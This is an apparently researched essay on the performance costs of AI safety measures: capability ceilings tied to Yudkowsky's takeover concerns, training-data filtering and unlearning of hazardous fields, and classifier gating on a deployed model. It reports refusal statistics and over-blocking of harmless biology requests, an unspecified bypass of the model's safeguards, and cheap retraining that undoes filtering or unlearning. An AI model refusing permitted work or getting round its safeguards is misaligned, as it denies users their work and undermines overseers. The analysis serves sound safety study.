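In a written conversation with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that making faster progress on alignment than humans can might itself be the pivotal act. Yudkowsky replied that this would be more dangerous than designing tiny self-replicating machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. Ngo, however, thought that an AI trained to answer questions and understand the world might lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. If so, a wide range of systems could help with alignment without yet being inclined to take over.

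Yudkowsky granted that an AI with the general ability of a "village idiot", trained only on fields like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world. He was more worried about one at Einstein's level. He also allowed that a fairly shallow system might prove a hard theorem through sheer memory and search, and said he would be extremely interested in any pivotal act that needed only proofs. But he doubted that alignment research is anything like proving theorems.

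The two therefore disagreed about both how much research ability the task needs and how far that ability can be separated from dangerous ability. Leike concedes that much of the daily work in alignment resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so an AI good enough to speed up alignment work could also speed up machine-learning research in general. A ceiling on overall ability can't prevent this without also limiting the AI's usefulness for alignment.

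Leike thinks an AI under the ceiling could be very inefficient and still be worth using, as long as it can do the research at all. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* considers two cases. In the first, each new generation of AI needs a fixed amount of alignment work, and a 1,000% tax raises that work from 1% to 11% of the cost of developing the model.

The share stays that low only if the tax doesn't rise much from one generation to the next. Each generation of AI does the alignment work for its successor, so a higher tax on one generation makes its work on the next more expensive. If the tax starts at 1,000% and doubles with each generation, the share rises from 11% to 21%, 41% and 81%, and by the fifth generation it is 161%, more than the cost of developing the model.

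In the second case, researchers need to find one solution that works for all later systems. The tax then matters only if it pushes the total cost above what humanity can raise in time. If $200 billion is available, a hundredfold increase is affordable for work that would otherwise cost $1 billion, but not for work that would cost $3 billion. This is why Leike would tolerate a tax of 10 or even 100 times.

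Both calculations assume that extra compute can make up for the lost ability. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* notes that more reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it previously could not do with any amount of compute at run time. A project could therefore use a hundred times as much compute to run a model that had too little training, and the model would still fail at those tasks.

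### Smaller models and less training

No developer has published how much performance a frontier model loses when its overall ability is capped for safety. But companies sell smaller versions of their best models to save money, and the gap in ability between the two gives a rough estimate. Epoch AI scores both on its capability index, where the frontier rises 14 points a year, so a 14-point gap equals 12 months of progress.

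| Smaller model | Full model | Gap in points | Months of frontier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.4 | 7.4 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | GPT-5 | 9.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | GPT-5.4 | 9.9 | 8.5 |

The individual scores have error ranges about ten points wide, so the differences between rows may mean little. Taken together, the scores suggest that using its small model instead of its large one would set a developer's capabilities back by four to nine months.

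Using an older model has a similar effect. GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight and a half months earlier.

Epoch AI's data also give some idea of how much capability is lost by training with less compute. Three families of open models from 2023 each include a large and a small version with known training compute. Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter model used a fifth of the compute of its 70-billion-parameter model and scored 8 points lower. On a logarithmic scale, that is about 11 points for each tenfold cut in compute. The same calculation gives 15 points for Qwen and 20 for Yi. At the frontier's current pace of improvement, a tenfold cut would set a model back by 10 to 17 months. These were small models that did no extended reasoning, so the range might be quite different for today's largest ones.

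Limiting compute or size is also a poor way to hold ability at a fixed level. The first GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations and scored 126. Kimi K2.5, released by the Chinese company Moonshot in January 2026, used less than a third as many and scored 148. A developer who had capped training compute just below GPT-4's to stay below its ability would have ended up far above it.

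A fixed limit on size also doesn't reliably cap ability, because models can improve without getting bigger. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, Inkling Small scored within a point of the full Inkling model on its index in July 2026 with less than a third of the parameters. In the same week, a new version of DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 10 points higher than the previous one. A developer who wanted to keep ability below a ceiling would have to test each model and keep lowering the permitted compute or size.

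### Less reasoning at run time

A developer can also train a model fully and limit how long it reasons before answering. Many models now have an effort setting for this. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 led the index with 58 points at maximum effort and scored 23 points less at low effort. Low effort therefore reduced the score by 40% and the average cost of a task by 90%, from $10.04 to $0.98. The score gap was 29 points for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 20 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

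On this index, Opus 5.5 would score about 35 at low effort, close to the 36 scored by the small Claude Haiku 5.5, so turning down a large model's reasoning loses about as much performance as choosing a small model. The small model is the more secure ceiling, because it needs further training or a lot of outside help to improve, whereas anyone who controls the effort setting can turn the large model back up in a moment.

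Limiting reasoning is closer to Yudkowsky's idea of restricting the AI's search, because the model has less room to consider unusual plans. But a user could get around the limit by splitting one long problem into many short ones. The limit also doesn't restrict what the model may think about, so it would shorten a search for better insulation as much as a search for ways to bribe the meter inspector.

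### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models give a broader picture of staying behind the frontier. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, from January to May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test, in which an open model has caught up unless the closed one is clearly better after allowing for measurement error. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six months.

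More recent figures are similar. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a public closed model first matched the score of each leading open model. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open models were 71 to 130 days behind when they were released.

Open models look further behind when developers can't see the test questions in advance. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten on private ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its index in October so that 60% of it used private tests or hidden answers, and the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new version also added harder, more practical tasks, so secrecy may not account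 for all of the change. Still, a developer who relied on public benchmarks would probably underestimate how much performance a ceiling gives up.

The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the cybersecurity scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier.

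The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model four months older on short, narrow tasks, but only one seven months older on longer simulated attacks. This is consistent with a small weakness at each step doing more damage over a long task.

### The falling price of a fixed level of ability

A system under a ceiling gets cheaper to run over time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for frontier models. Epoch AI found a much wider range, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The steepest declines were the most recent, so they may not last.

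At the rate Gundlach and colleagues give, a developer paying ten times the normal price for a given result would pay today's normal price after 12 to 17 months. If the developer paid a hundred times the normal price, this would take two to three years. The restricted system becomes easier to afford, but the unrestricted system gets cheaper too. If both prices fall tenfold, a restricted system that costs ten times as much as its rival today will still cost ten times as much.

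Some small models are already cheap. Willison (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Meta charges $0.10 per million input tokens for Muse Ember, which it built to do repetitive work while a bigger model plans. This is a sensible way to save money, but it is almost the opposite of what the minimality principle requires, because it restricts the small model to routine steps and gives the planning that worries Yudkowsky to the most capable model available.

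### Why commercial gaps are only a proxy

Open-weight models trail the frontier for reasons unrelated to safety, partly because many of their developers are Chinese companies with limited access to the best chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the lag could widen to as much as nine months with tighter American export rules and measures to stop companies from training their models on a rival's answers. A frontier developer that chose the same ceiling could probably reach it sooner and more cheaply because it would have better chips.

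Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, may make weaker models look cheaper to build than they are. According to Tom's Hardware, many people believe Chinese developers have relied on it, though several of the developers deny this. A project that followed the minimality principle would have no unrestricted model to learn from unless someone else had built one, so it might need much more compute than Kimi K2.5 to get the same score.

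The baseline is also uncertain, because these comparisons mostly use models sold to the public, and the leading companies do not always release their strongest systems. The gap between a capped model and what a developer could build without a ceiling may therefore be larger than the published gaps.

An average score can also hide abilities that a safety ceiling ought to limit. In October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult academic questions, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, with 67%. A rule based on the average would have classed it as well behind the frontier, even though it led on the coding test.

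A model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. GLM-5.3 trails the frontier by six to seven months on cybersecurity, so a developer who wanted a ceiling low enough to prevent such attacks would have to set it even further back, and would lose correspondingly more of the model's other abilities.

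## What does it cost to keep a field of knowledge out of a model?

A developer worried about a single subject can use domain removal to keep just that subject out of a model. How much this weakens the model's other abilities depends on how much they relied on the missing knowledge. In experiments so far, performance has barely dropped on distant subjects but has sometimes dropped a lot on closely related ones.

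### Filtering the training text

The simplest method is data filtering. The developer labels a sample of text as belonging to the forget domain or not, usually with help from an existing AI, and trains a small classifier on those labels. It runs the classifier over all the training data, removes any text that scores above a chosen threshold, and trains the model on the rest. It then tests the model on the forget and retain domains, along with an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered data.

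A low threshold removes more of the unwanted subject but also more harmless text. Rathi and Radford tried thresholds that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and the stricter filters made their models worse in all areas.

It also matters whether the filter removes whole documents or individual tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half the tokens in those documents were medical. Medical material was also scattered through the rest of the text, and only about 23% of documents contained none. One article in the sample, about growing vegetables in water, mentions E. coli and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter has to either remove the whole article or keep that sentence.

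Token filtering targets only the unwanted words. One version lets the model read those words but doesn't train it to predict them, and the other replaces them with a blank placeholder.

Replacing medical tokens worked far better than filtering whole documents. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, it produced a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold on medical text, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. Rathi and Radford gave bigger models proportionally more text, so compute grew roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model about as well as an unfiltered one with 330 million. A 22-million-parameter model is smaller than any in their main series, which started at 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure is approximate.

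The filtered models showed no noticeable loss on multiple-choice tests of the retained subjects. When Rathi and Radford looked more closely, they found that token filtering slightly reduced scores in biology, the nearest retained field, but not in other sciences or the humanities.

### The cost to biology

Multiple-choice scores are a blunt measure for models this small, because a model can lose a good deal of knowledge and still pick the same answers. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medical experiment at four sizes up to 1.03 billion parameters and used a more sensitive measure: the loss on the text of the correct answer. A higher loss means that the model finds the right answer less likely. For their largest models, the loss rose above that of an unfiltered model by these amounts:

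| Method | Medicine | Biology | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

Token filtering reduced performance on biology about eight times as much as on general questions. With either kind of filtering alone, performance fell about a third as much in biology as in medicine. The drop in biology is much larger than the "slight" reduction in Rathi and Radford's test scores would suggest, although the two groups did not use identical filters.

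Some of this loss comes from where the developer draws the boundary. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes human physiology, immunology, virology and medical genetics, all of which a biology student would expect to study. It leaves out psychiatry, public health and childcare. A narrower definition would do less damage to the model's knowledge of biology but leave it knowing more medicine.

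The damage to a neighbouring field also depends on the method, so at least part of it is avoidable. The last row of the table shows Glarou and Jaggi's own approach. They filtered out medical documents, then used some of them in one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Biology lost only one unit for every seven that medicine lost.

### Putting the knowledge where it can be deleted

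Shilov and colleagues used a different method, selective gradient masking, which trains the model on the unwanted text but controls which parameters store the knowledge. Training normally adjusts all of a model's parameters a little after each batch of text. They reserved a small share of the parameters for biology. When they trained on an article labelled as biology, they updated only the reserved parameters. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved parameters off so that the model learned to work without them. They trained on everything else normally. At the end, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

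This method tolerates bad labels better than filtering does. If a biology article is unlabelled, a filtered model learns from it. With this method, the reserved parameters already handle biology, so they tend to absorb most of what the article teaches, and the developer deletes it with the rest of the biology knowledge.

The main experiment used a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia, in which biology made up 3.7% of the text. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They expressed the results as compute penalties:

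| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Masking's 38% loss in neighbouring subjects is more worrying than its 5% loss in general knowledge. A 38% loss corresponds to a slowdown of 1.6. If effective compute grows by a factor of 50 a year, the central estimate used earlier, the developer would be about six weeks behind in those subjects, compared with a week for the weak filter and three and a half months for the strict one. The 38% is an average over three subjects, and medicine, which is probably the closest of them to biology, may have lost more.

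The negative numbers mean that the filtered models did better on general knowledge than the unfiltered one, having trained more on other subjects. But removing 3.7% of the text makes room for only about 4% more of everything else, which seems too little to explain a 10% gain. The model may also have had more spare capacity, or converting small differences in loss into compute may be accurate only to within several percentage points. If the conversion is that imprecise, the 5% penalty for masking is also uncertain.

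The gain from filtering depends on having other text to use. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the case where a developer has plenty of compute but too little text. Large models with enough training then benefited even from text that developers normally discard as poor. A frontier developer that already uses nearly all the good text it can find might therefore gain nothing from filtering, and its model might lose some general knowledge.

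Before the deletion, the model is a poor biology expert. In the standard set-up it had an 85% penalty on biology, because so few parameters had been free to learn it. A looser version of the method cut this penalty to 30%, but the penalty after the deletion was then 88%, compared with 99% in the standard set-up. The developer has to choose between a better expert model and a more thorough removal.

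### Larger models and more dangerous subjects

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters, and tried to keep out knowledge closer to the real worry, that related to biological weapons. The first filter flagged any document containing at least two keywords from a list drawn from scientific papers on the subject. It flagged 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A second filter, a small classifier, could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones.

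The classifier used only an estimated 0.83% as much compute as training the model. In the final stage of training, filtering by keywords alone removed 9.36% of documents. Adding the classifier reduced this to 4.96%, because it classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless. Shilov and colleagues put the classifier's precision at 44%, which means that more than half of what it flagged was still not hazardous.

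O'Brien and colleagues nevertheless found no loss on tests unrelated to biology, including common-sense reasoning, reading comprehension and 53 academic and professional subjects. They replaced the removed documents with others so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. They warn that removing so much text could change a model's behaviour in ways standard tests don't detect.

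Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the masking idea to several subjects at once. They gave a model a separate removable module for each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The developer can switch modules on or off for different users, whereas filtering would need a new training run for every combination of subjects.

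At 800 million parameters, filtered models did as well on general text as an unrestricted model trained with 1% less compute, and the modular model came close to that. The result is encouraging, but each of the four subjects made up only 0.25% of the training text, so filtering removed little of it. The general text also included ordinary scientific papers, which would have taught the model much of the background to virology and nuclear physics.

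### What happens as models grow

Filtering removes knowledge more thoroughly from larger models. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the slowdown on medicine grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Roland and colleagues found the same pattern in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. As size increased, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the removed subjects and stayed small on the retained ones.

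Their explanation is that a small model mostly learns grammar and common words, which help it predict text on any subject. It can learn these as easily from history articles as from virology papers. A larger model has already learned them, so more of its further improvement comes from facts about viruses, which a filtered model can't learn from the rest of its training data.

Models that work on proteins instead of words behave similarly. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, then measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. Going from the smallest size to the largest improved the filtered models' predictions for viral proteins only 36% as much as it improved the unfiltered models',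 compared with 99% for other proteins. The filtered models also predicted the sequences of non-viral proteins almost exactly as well as the unfiltered ones.

Removing viral proteins had practically no effect on performance in neighbouring areas, whereas removing medicine made performance in biology considerably worse. The protein models apparently learned little from viruses that helped them with anything else. A developer can't assume that the next subject will be as easy to separate as viral proteins, and has to measure the effect of removing it.

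There is little evidence on whether filtering out one field harms a closely related field more as models get larger. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment, document filtering raised the loss on biology questions by 0.49, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.44 from the smallest model to the largest, with no clear trend. Token filtering harmed biology most at the largest size, but they had also made the filter harsher there. Roland and colleagues' explanation gives some reason to expect the harm to grow. If a larger model's progress in biology comes increasingly from specialised facts, and some of those facts appear mainly in medical text, removing that text will do more harm.

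Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn the forbidden subject anyway, from the few examples that slip past the filter or from material a user gives it. The restriction would then stop working, but any performance lost to the filtering would not come back.

### Removing the knowledge afterwards

A developer can also train an ordinary model and try to erase the subject later, which is called unlearning. One common method, RMU, scrambles the model's internal response to text on that subject and is meant to leave its other responses unchanged. Unlearning takes much less compute than training a new model, and a developer can try it on an existing one.

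But unlearning doesn't do less harm to neighbouring subjects than filtering does. When Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model already trained on filtered documents, the increase in loss on biology questions grew from 0.44 to 1.13. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, a different unlearning method did about as little harm to general abilities as filtering did.

The bigger drawback is that unlearning is easy to undo. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, the model unlearned with RMU regained the lost knowledge after 50 steps of further training on a mixture that included biology, while the model with masked gradients and the strictly filtered model each needed 350. One of O'Brien and colleagues' unlearned models recovered much of its dangerous knowledge after further training on ordinary Wikipedia text, but their filtered models did not.

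Filtering can also be undone. Maiwald and colleagues spent at most about $80 on computing to restore what their largest protein model had lost, and they estimate that undoing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. That assumes the attacker already has suitable text to train on. O'Brien and colleagues point out that assembling the material for one well-known set of hazard tests cost more than $200,000.

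This matters most for models that anyone can download. Under the minimality principle, the developer would presumably keep its system secure, so a stranger with $80 is less of a concern. But a system that could search the web or retrain itself could fill the gap on its own. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant passage.

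### How far these results carry

All of these models were small. The largest, O'Brien and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter models, performed worse than other open models of the same size, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half the questions correctly on a test of hazardous biology. The other experiments used smaller models and, apart from the work on proteins, relied mainly on loss or multiple-choice questions. None of the experiments tested whether a filtered model could complete a long task.

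The subjects were also well suited to filtering, because medicine, biology and virology consist largely of facts, and a fact about a particular virus appears in relatively few documents. Filtering has worked less well on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that other researchers had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found them no more consistently resistant to tampering than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a model can work out how to be rude or go along with a harmful request without precise knowledge. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction between broad fields of knowledge, where filtering seems to work better, and narrower behaviours.

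That limitation is serious for the minimality principle because Yudkowsky is concerned with kinds of thinking, such as searching for plans across every domain. Recipes, chess books and novels all contain examples of planning, so a filter that removed every example would leave too little data to train a capable model.

Some harmful skills are also nearly the same as useful ones. To fix a security hole, a programmer has to understand how someone would exploit it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether filtering can limit offensive hacking when it is so closely intertwined with defence. If a developer can't separate the two, removing one means losing the other entirely.

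### Removing many fields at once

A system restricted to one task would lack many fields of knowledge, and adding up the performance lost by removing each one alone could give the wrong total. Suppose the company building a model to design bridges wants to remove both chemistry and naval engineering. Articles on chemistry and on ship repair both explain rust. If the company removes only one of these subjects, the model can still learn about rust from the other, and performance might fall by 2%. If it removes both, the model learns nothing about rust, and performance might fall by 40%.

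The total loss from removing two subjects can also be less than the sum of the losses from removing each alone, because some skills need both. Choosing a protective paint takes both chemistry and materials science, so removing either one ruins the skill, and removing the other as well does it no further harm.

Even if the subjects are unrelated, the combined effect of removing them can be smaller or larger than the sum of the separate effects, depending on the unit. Suppose ten removals each have a compute penalty of 5% and don't interact. The model keeps 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of its useful compute, so the combined penalty is about 40%, which is less than the 50% total of the separate penalties. But the slowdown is 1.67, so the developer needs 67% more compute. Each removal alone would need 5.3% more, for a total of only 53%.

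Nobody appears to have removed closely related fields separately and then together to compare the losses in performance. Shilov and colleagues came closest with their strict filter, which removed four neighbouring sciences without reducing general knowledge. But their general test covered culture, geography, history and society, and they reported no separate results for physics or engineering, where the loss of chemistry would be more likely to show.

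Roland and colleagues removed three or four subjects at a time, but did not measure how removing each one alone affected performance. Virology scores in their modular model stayed about the same whether the other three modules were on or off, which suggests that virology doesn't depend much on nuclear physics or Lisp. In a separate test on children's stories, they raised the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, and performance on the remaining stories stayed flat. But the removable topics always made up 20% of the training text, so the test shows that dividing the same amount of text into more topics is harmless, but doesn't measure the effect of removing more text.

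Imprecise filters add to the problem. The keyword filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 8% of documents to keep out one hazardous subject. Ten such filters, acting independently, would remove 58% of the text. Ten filters as selective as the two-stage version would remove about 40%. The developer would run short of replacement text long before it had a model that knew only one field.

The behaviorist genie, which is supposed to know a great deal about matter and very little about human minds, would be harder still to build. Although medicine has its own journals and vocabulary, Rathi and Radford found traces of it in about three-quarters of their documents. People's motives and beliefs come up in almost everything people write, including the engineering reports the genie would need to read.

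## What have restrictions on deployed models cost their users?

The filtering experiments used small models that nobody relies on for work. In 2026 Anthropic restricted some of the most capable models on sale. It put Claude Fable 5 behind classifiers and tried to limit the hacking skills of its Opus models during training. The effect of the classifiers is easier to study because Fable 5 can be compared with Mythos 5, which is the same model with some of the classifiers removed. Most commercial models have no such counterpart.

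### One model in two versions

Where its classifiers fire, Fable 5 does about as well as the fallback model, Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair. Compared with Mythos 5, the performance a user loses is therefore:

loss = share of requests handed over × gap between the two models on those requests

*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by about 7 points on this test. If that lead also holds on the refused questions, handing them to Opus 4.8 lowered Fable 5's score by only about 0.6 of a point.

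In cybersecurity both factors are large. Fable 5's classifiers stopped it from making any progress on Anthropic's tests of offensive hacking, so Opus 4.8 would do nearly all such work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, a later model, reports that in a test of turning known bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. Fable 5's users therefore lose about 80 percentage points on this test.

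When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic said that under 5% of sessions on average involved any fallback. This is a crude measure of the effect on users, because a long conversation in which one chemistry question triggered a fallback counts the same as a conversation that Opus 4.8 handled from start to finish. A switch in the middle of a day-long programming job could also do far more damage than a switch in a short chat.

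The classifiers also covered work on building frontier language models. Anthropic's first safeguard for that work made the model less effective instead of handing the request to Opus. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called this "the damaging part of the safety story". Anthropic switched to the ordinary fallback to Opus within two days. Users can see when a fallback happens because Anthropic's apps tell them which model answered. A deliberately weakened answer from Fable 5 would be much harder to measure.

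### What independent testers found

Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 to the public, so Vals AI, which tests models on economically useful work, could not compare it directly with its twin, Fable 5. Instead, Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, first letting Opus 4.8 retry the questions Fable 5 refused and then counting every refusal as a failure.

| Test | Refusals retried by Opus 4.8 | Refusals counted as failures |
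|---|---|---|
| Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |

Fable 5 refused very little of the Vals Index, which combines many kinds of work. If Opus 4.8 solved about three-quarters of the refused tasks, a drop of 0.22 points means that refusals made up about 0.3% of the index. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures took Fable 5 from second place to 94th, which implies that it refused about 40% of the questions.

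Each column describes a real group of customers. People using Anthropic's apps got the fallback automatically. Developers who connected their own software to the model got a refusal unless they had switched the fallback on, so some of them could have avoided most of the loss by changing a setting.

Neither column shows the loss relative to Mythos 5. On GPQA Diamond, the fallback restored almost the whole score because Opus 4.8 can also answer most of the questions. Research is a harder test of what biologists lost. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. A biologist with the fallback switched on might therefore well notice the restriction when planning an experiment, even if they would hardly notice it on an exam question.

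Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, is closer to real work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the exam's tasks, often switching to Opus 4.8 partway through. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, while Opus 4.8 passed 15.8% of those same tasks. The pass rate on tasks that involved a switch was 17.6%.

If Fable 5 would have kept its 7-point lead on the diverted tasks, the restriction lowered its overall score by up to 2.5 points. It scored 22.0%, against 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the classifiers may have kept it out of first place. The estimate is rough, partly because the published figures are slightly inconsistent. If 35% of tasks were diverted, the two pass rates would average 21.0%. An average of 22.0% implies that only about 15% were diverted, which would make the loss closer to 1 point.

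Some organisations could not use Fable 5 at all, because Anthropic required every customer to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days to check for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning puzzles, refused to expose its private questions on those terms and did not run its verified tests. A law firm or hospital with strict confidentiality rules might have had to refuse too, even if its requests were harmless. Eligible customers could opt out of the retention in a later version, according to Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2*.

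### Who bears the loss

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each use Fable 5 ten times a week. Four are biologists, and the classifiers send all their sessions to Opus 4.8. The other 96 never trigger a fallback. Overall, 4% of sessions fall back, which is below Anthropic's 5% figure. The rate would be the same if every employee had one session in 25 fall back, but that would be a minor nuisance for everyone, whereas the four biologists can't use the model they paid for.

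Fable 5 at launch was much closer to the first case. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries. Vals AI found that the model refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity.

The session rate can also fall without any change to the classifiers. If the four biologists give up and move to another company's model, it drops to zero. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

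Unlike gating, a capability ceiling would give a weaker model to everyone with a hard enough task, including the 96 employees whom gating did not affect. The cybersecurity and biology results are therefore more informative about the minimality principle than the figure of under 5%, because they come from users who had to work with a less able system.

### The June suspension

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models. It had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said Fable 5 would return on July 1.

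For 19 days every customer lost all access to Fable 5, including those who had never triggered a classifier. A customer who used it at a steady rate and had 5% of sessions fall back would take 380 days to lose as many sessions.

Whether the suspension counts as a cost of the restriction depends on what customers would have had otherwise. Anthropic would not have sold the model to the public without safeguards, so they would have had Opus 4.8 all along. But the suspension does point to a weakness of gating compared with a ceiling. When an ability is still in the model, a reported way around the safeguards can be enough for a government to cut off all the model's users. Anthropic's customers lost access even though Anthropic found in its own tests that several weaker models could do everything in the Amazon report.

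After the suspension, users also got a new classifier, which Anthropic trained and which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company gave no figure for the increase. The launch estimate of under 5% and the independent tests both predate this classifier, so programmers who came back in July probably had more interruptions than those figures suggest.

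### Fewer fallbacks, and the reasons

On August 7 Anthropic updated the biology classifier, and in its tests the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. People asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork benefited most, as did doctors and nurses. Fable 5 still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update therefore did little for people doing that work, who had lost the most.

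Anthropic can reduce fallbacks by building a classifier that better distinguishes safe requests from dangerous ones, or by deciding to allow more. The biology update did both. At launch, Anthropic had deliberately blocked many questions that were very likely harmless, as a safety margin. It then rewrote the rules to exempt ordinary medical and educational questions, and retrained the classifier to recognise them. The effects of the two changes are hard to separate, because the new rules alone would not have helped if the classifier still couldn't tell a patient's question from a weapons researcher's. Anthropic has not said how much each change contributed.

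Fable 5.1, released on September 1, did something similar for cybersecurity. MacRumors (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, should see around 60% fewer false positives. Axios describes the same figure as a fall in interventions per session, which is a different measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says that the model may now look for vulnerabilities in source code, which Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. This policy change would reduce interventions even if the classifier made just as many mistakes as before.

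Some evidence suggests that the classifier also improved. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5.1's safeguards caught all the harmful examples while blocking much less of the defensive work, such as repairing known flaws. Loosening the classifier alone would probably have let more harmful requests through. But nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the 60% came from better detection. If the figure uses the stricter July classifier as its baseline, part of the improvement may only have undone the June change.

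The other half of the loss, the gap between the two models, narrowed for biology and widened for cybersecurity. Since late July, Fable's blocked biology requests have gone to Opus 5 instead of the weaker Opus 4.8, so biologists lose less capability in each fallback. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. On the Firefox test, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of attempts, which widened the gap from 80 points to 89. Fable 5.1's users have fewer cybersecurity fallbacks but lose more capability in each one.

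Vetted users can avoid much of this. Anthropic lets approved security teams and life scientists apply for versions with fewer restrictions. But it limited Mythos 5.1 to American companies and individuals in its trusted access programs, so a vaccine researcher in Kenya would not have had access.

The loss now looks small for scientific work in general. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and that Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. This compares the twins directly, and the 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. Losses on some individual tasks are probably still larger than the average, as they were in June.

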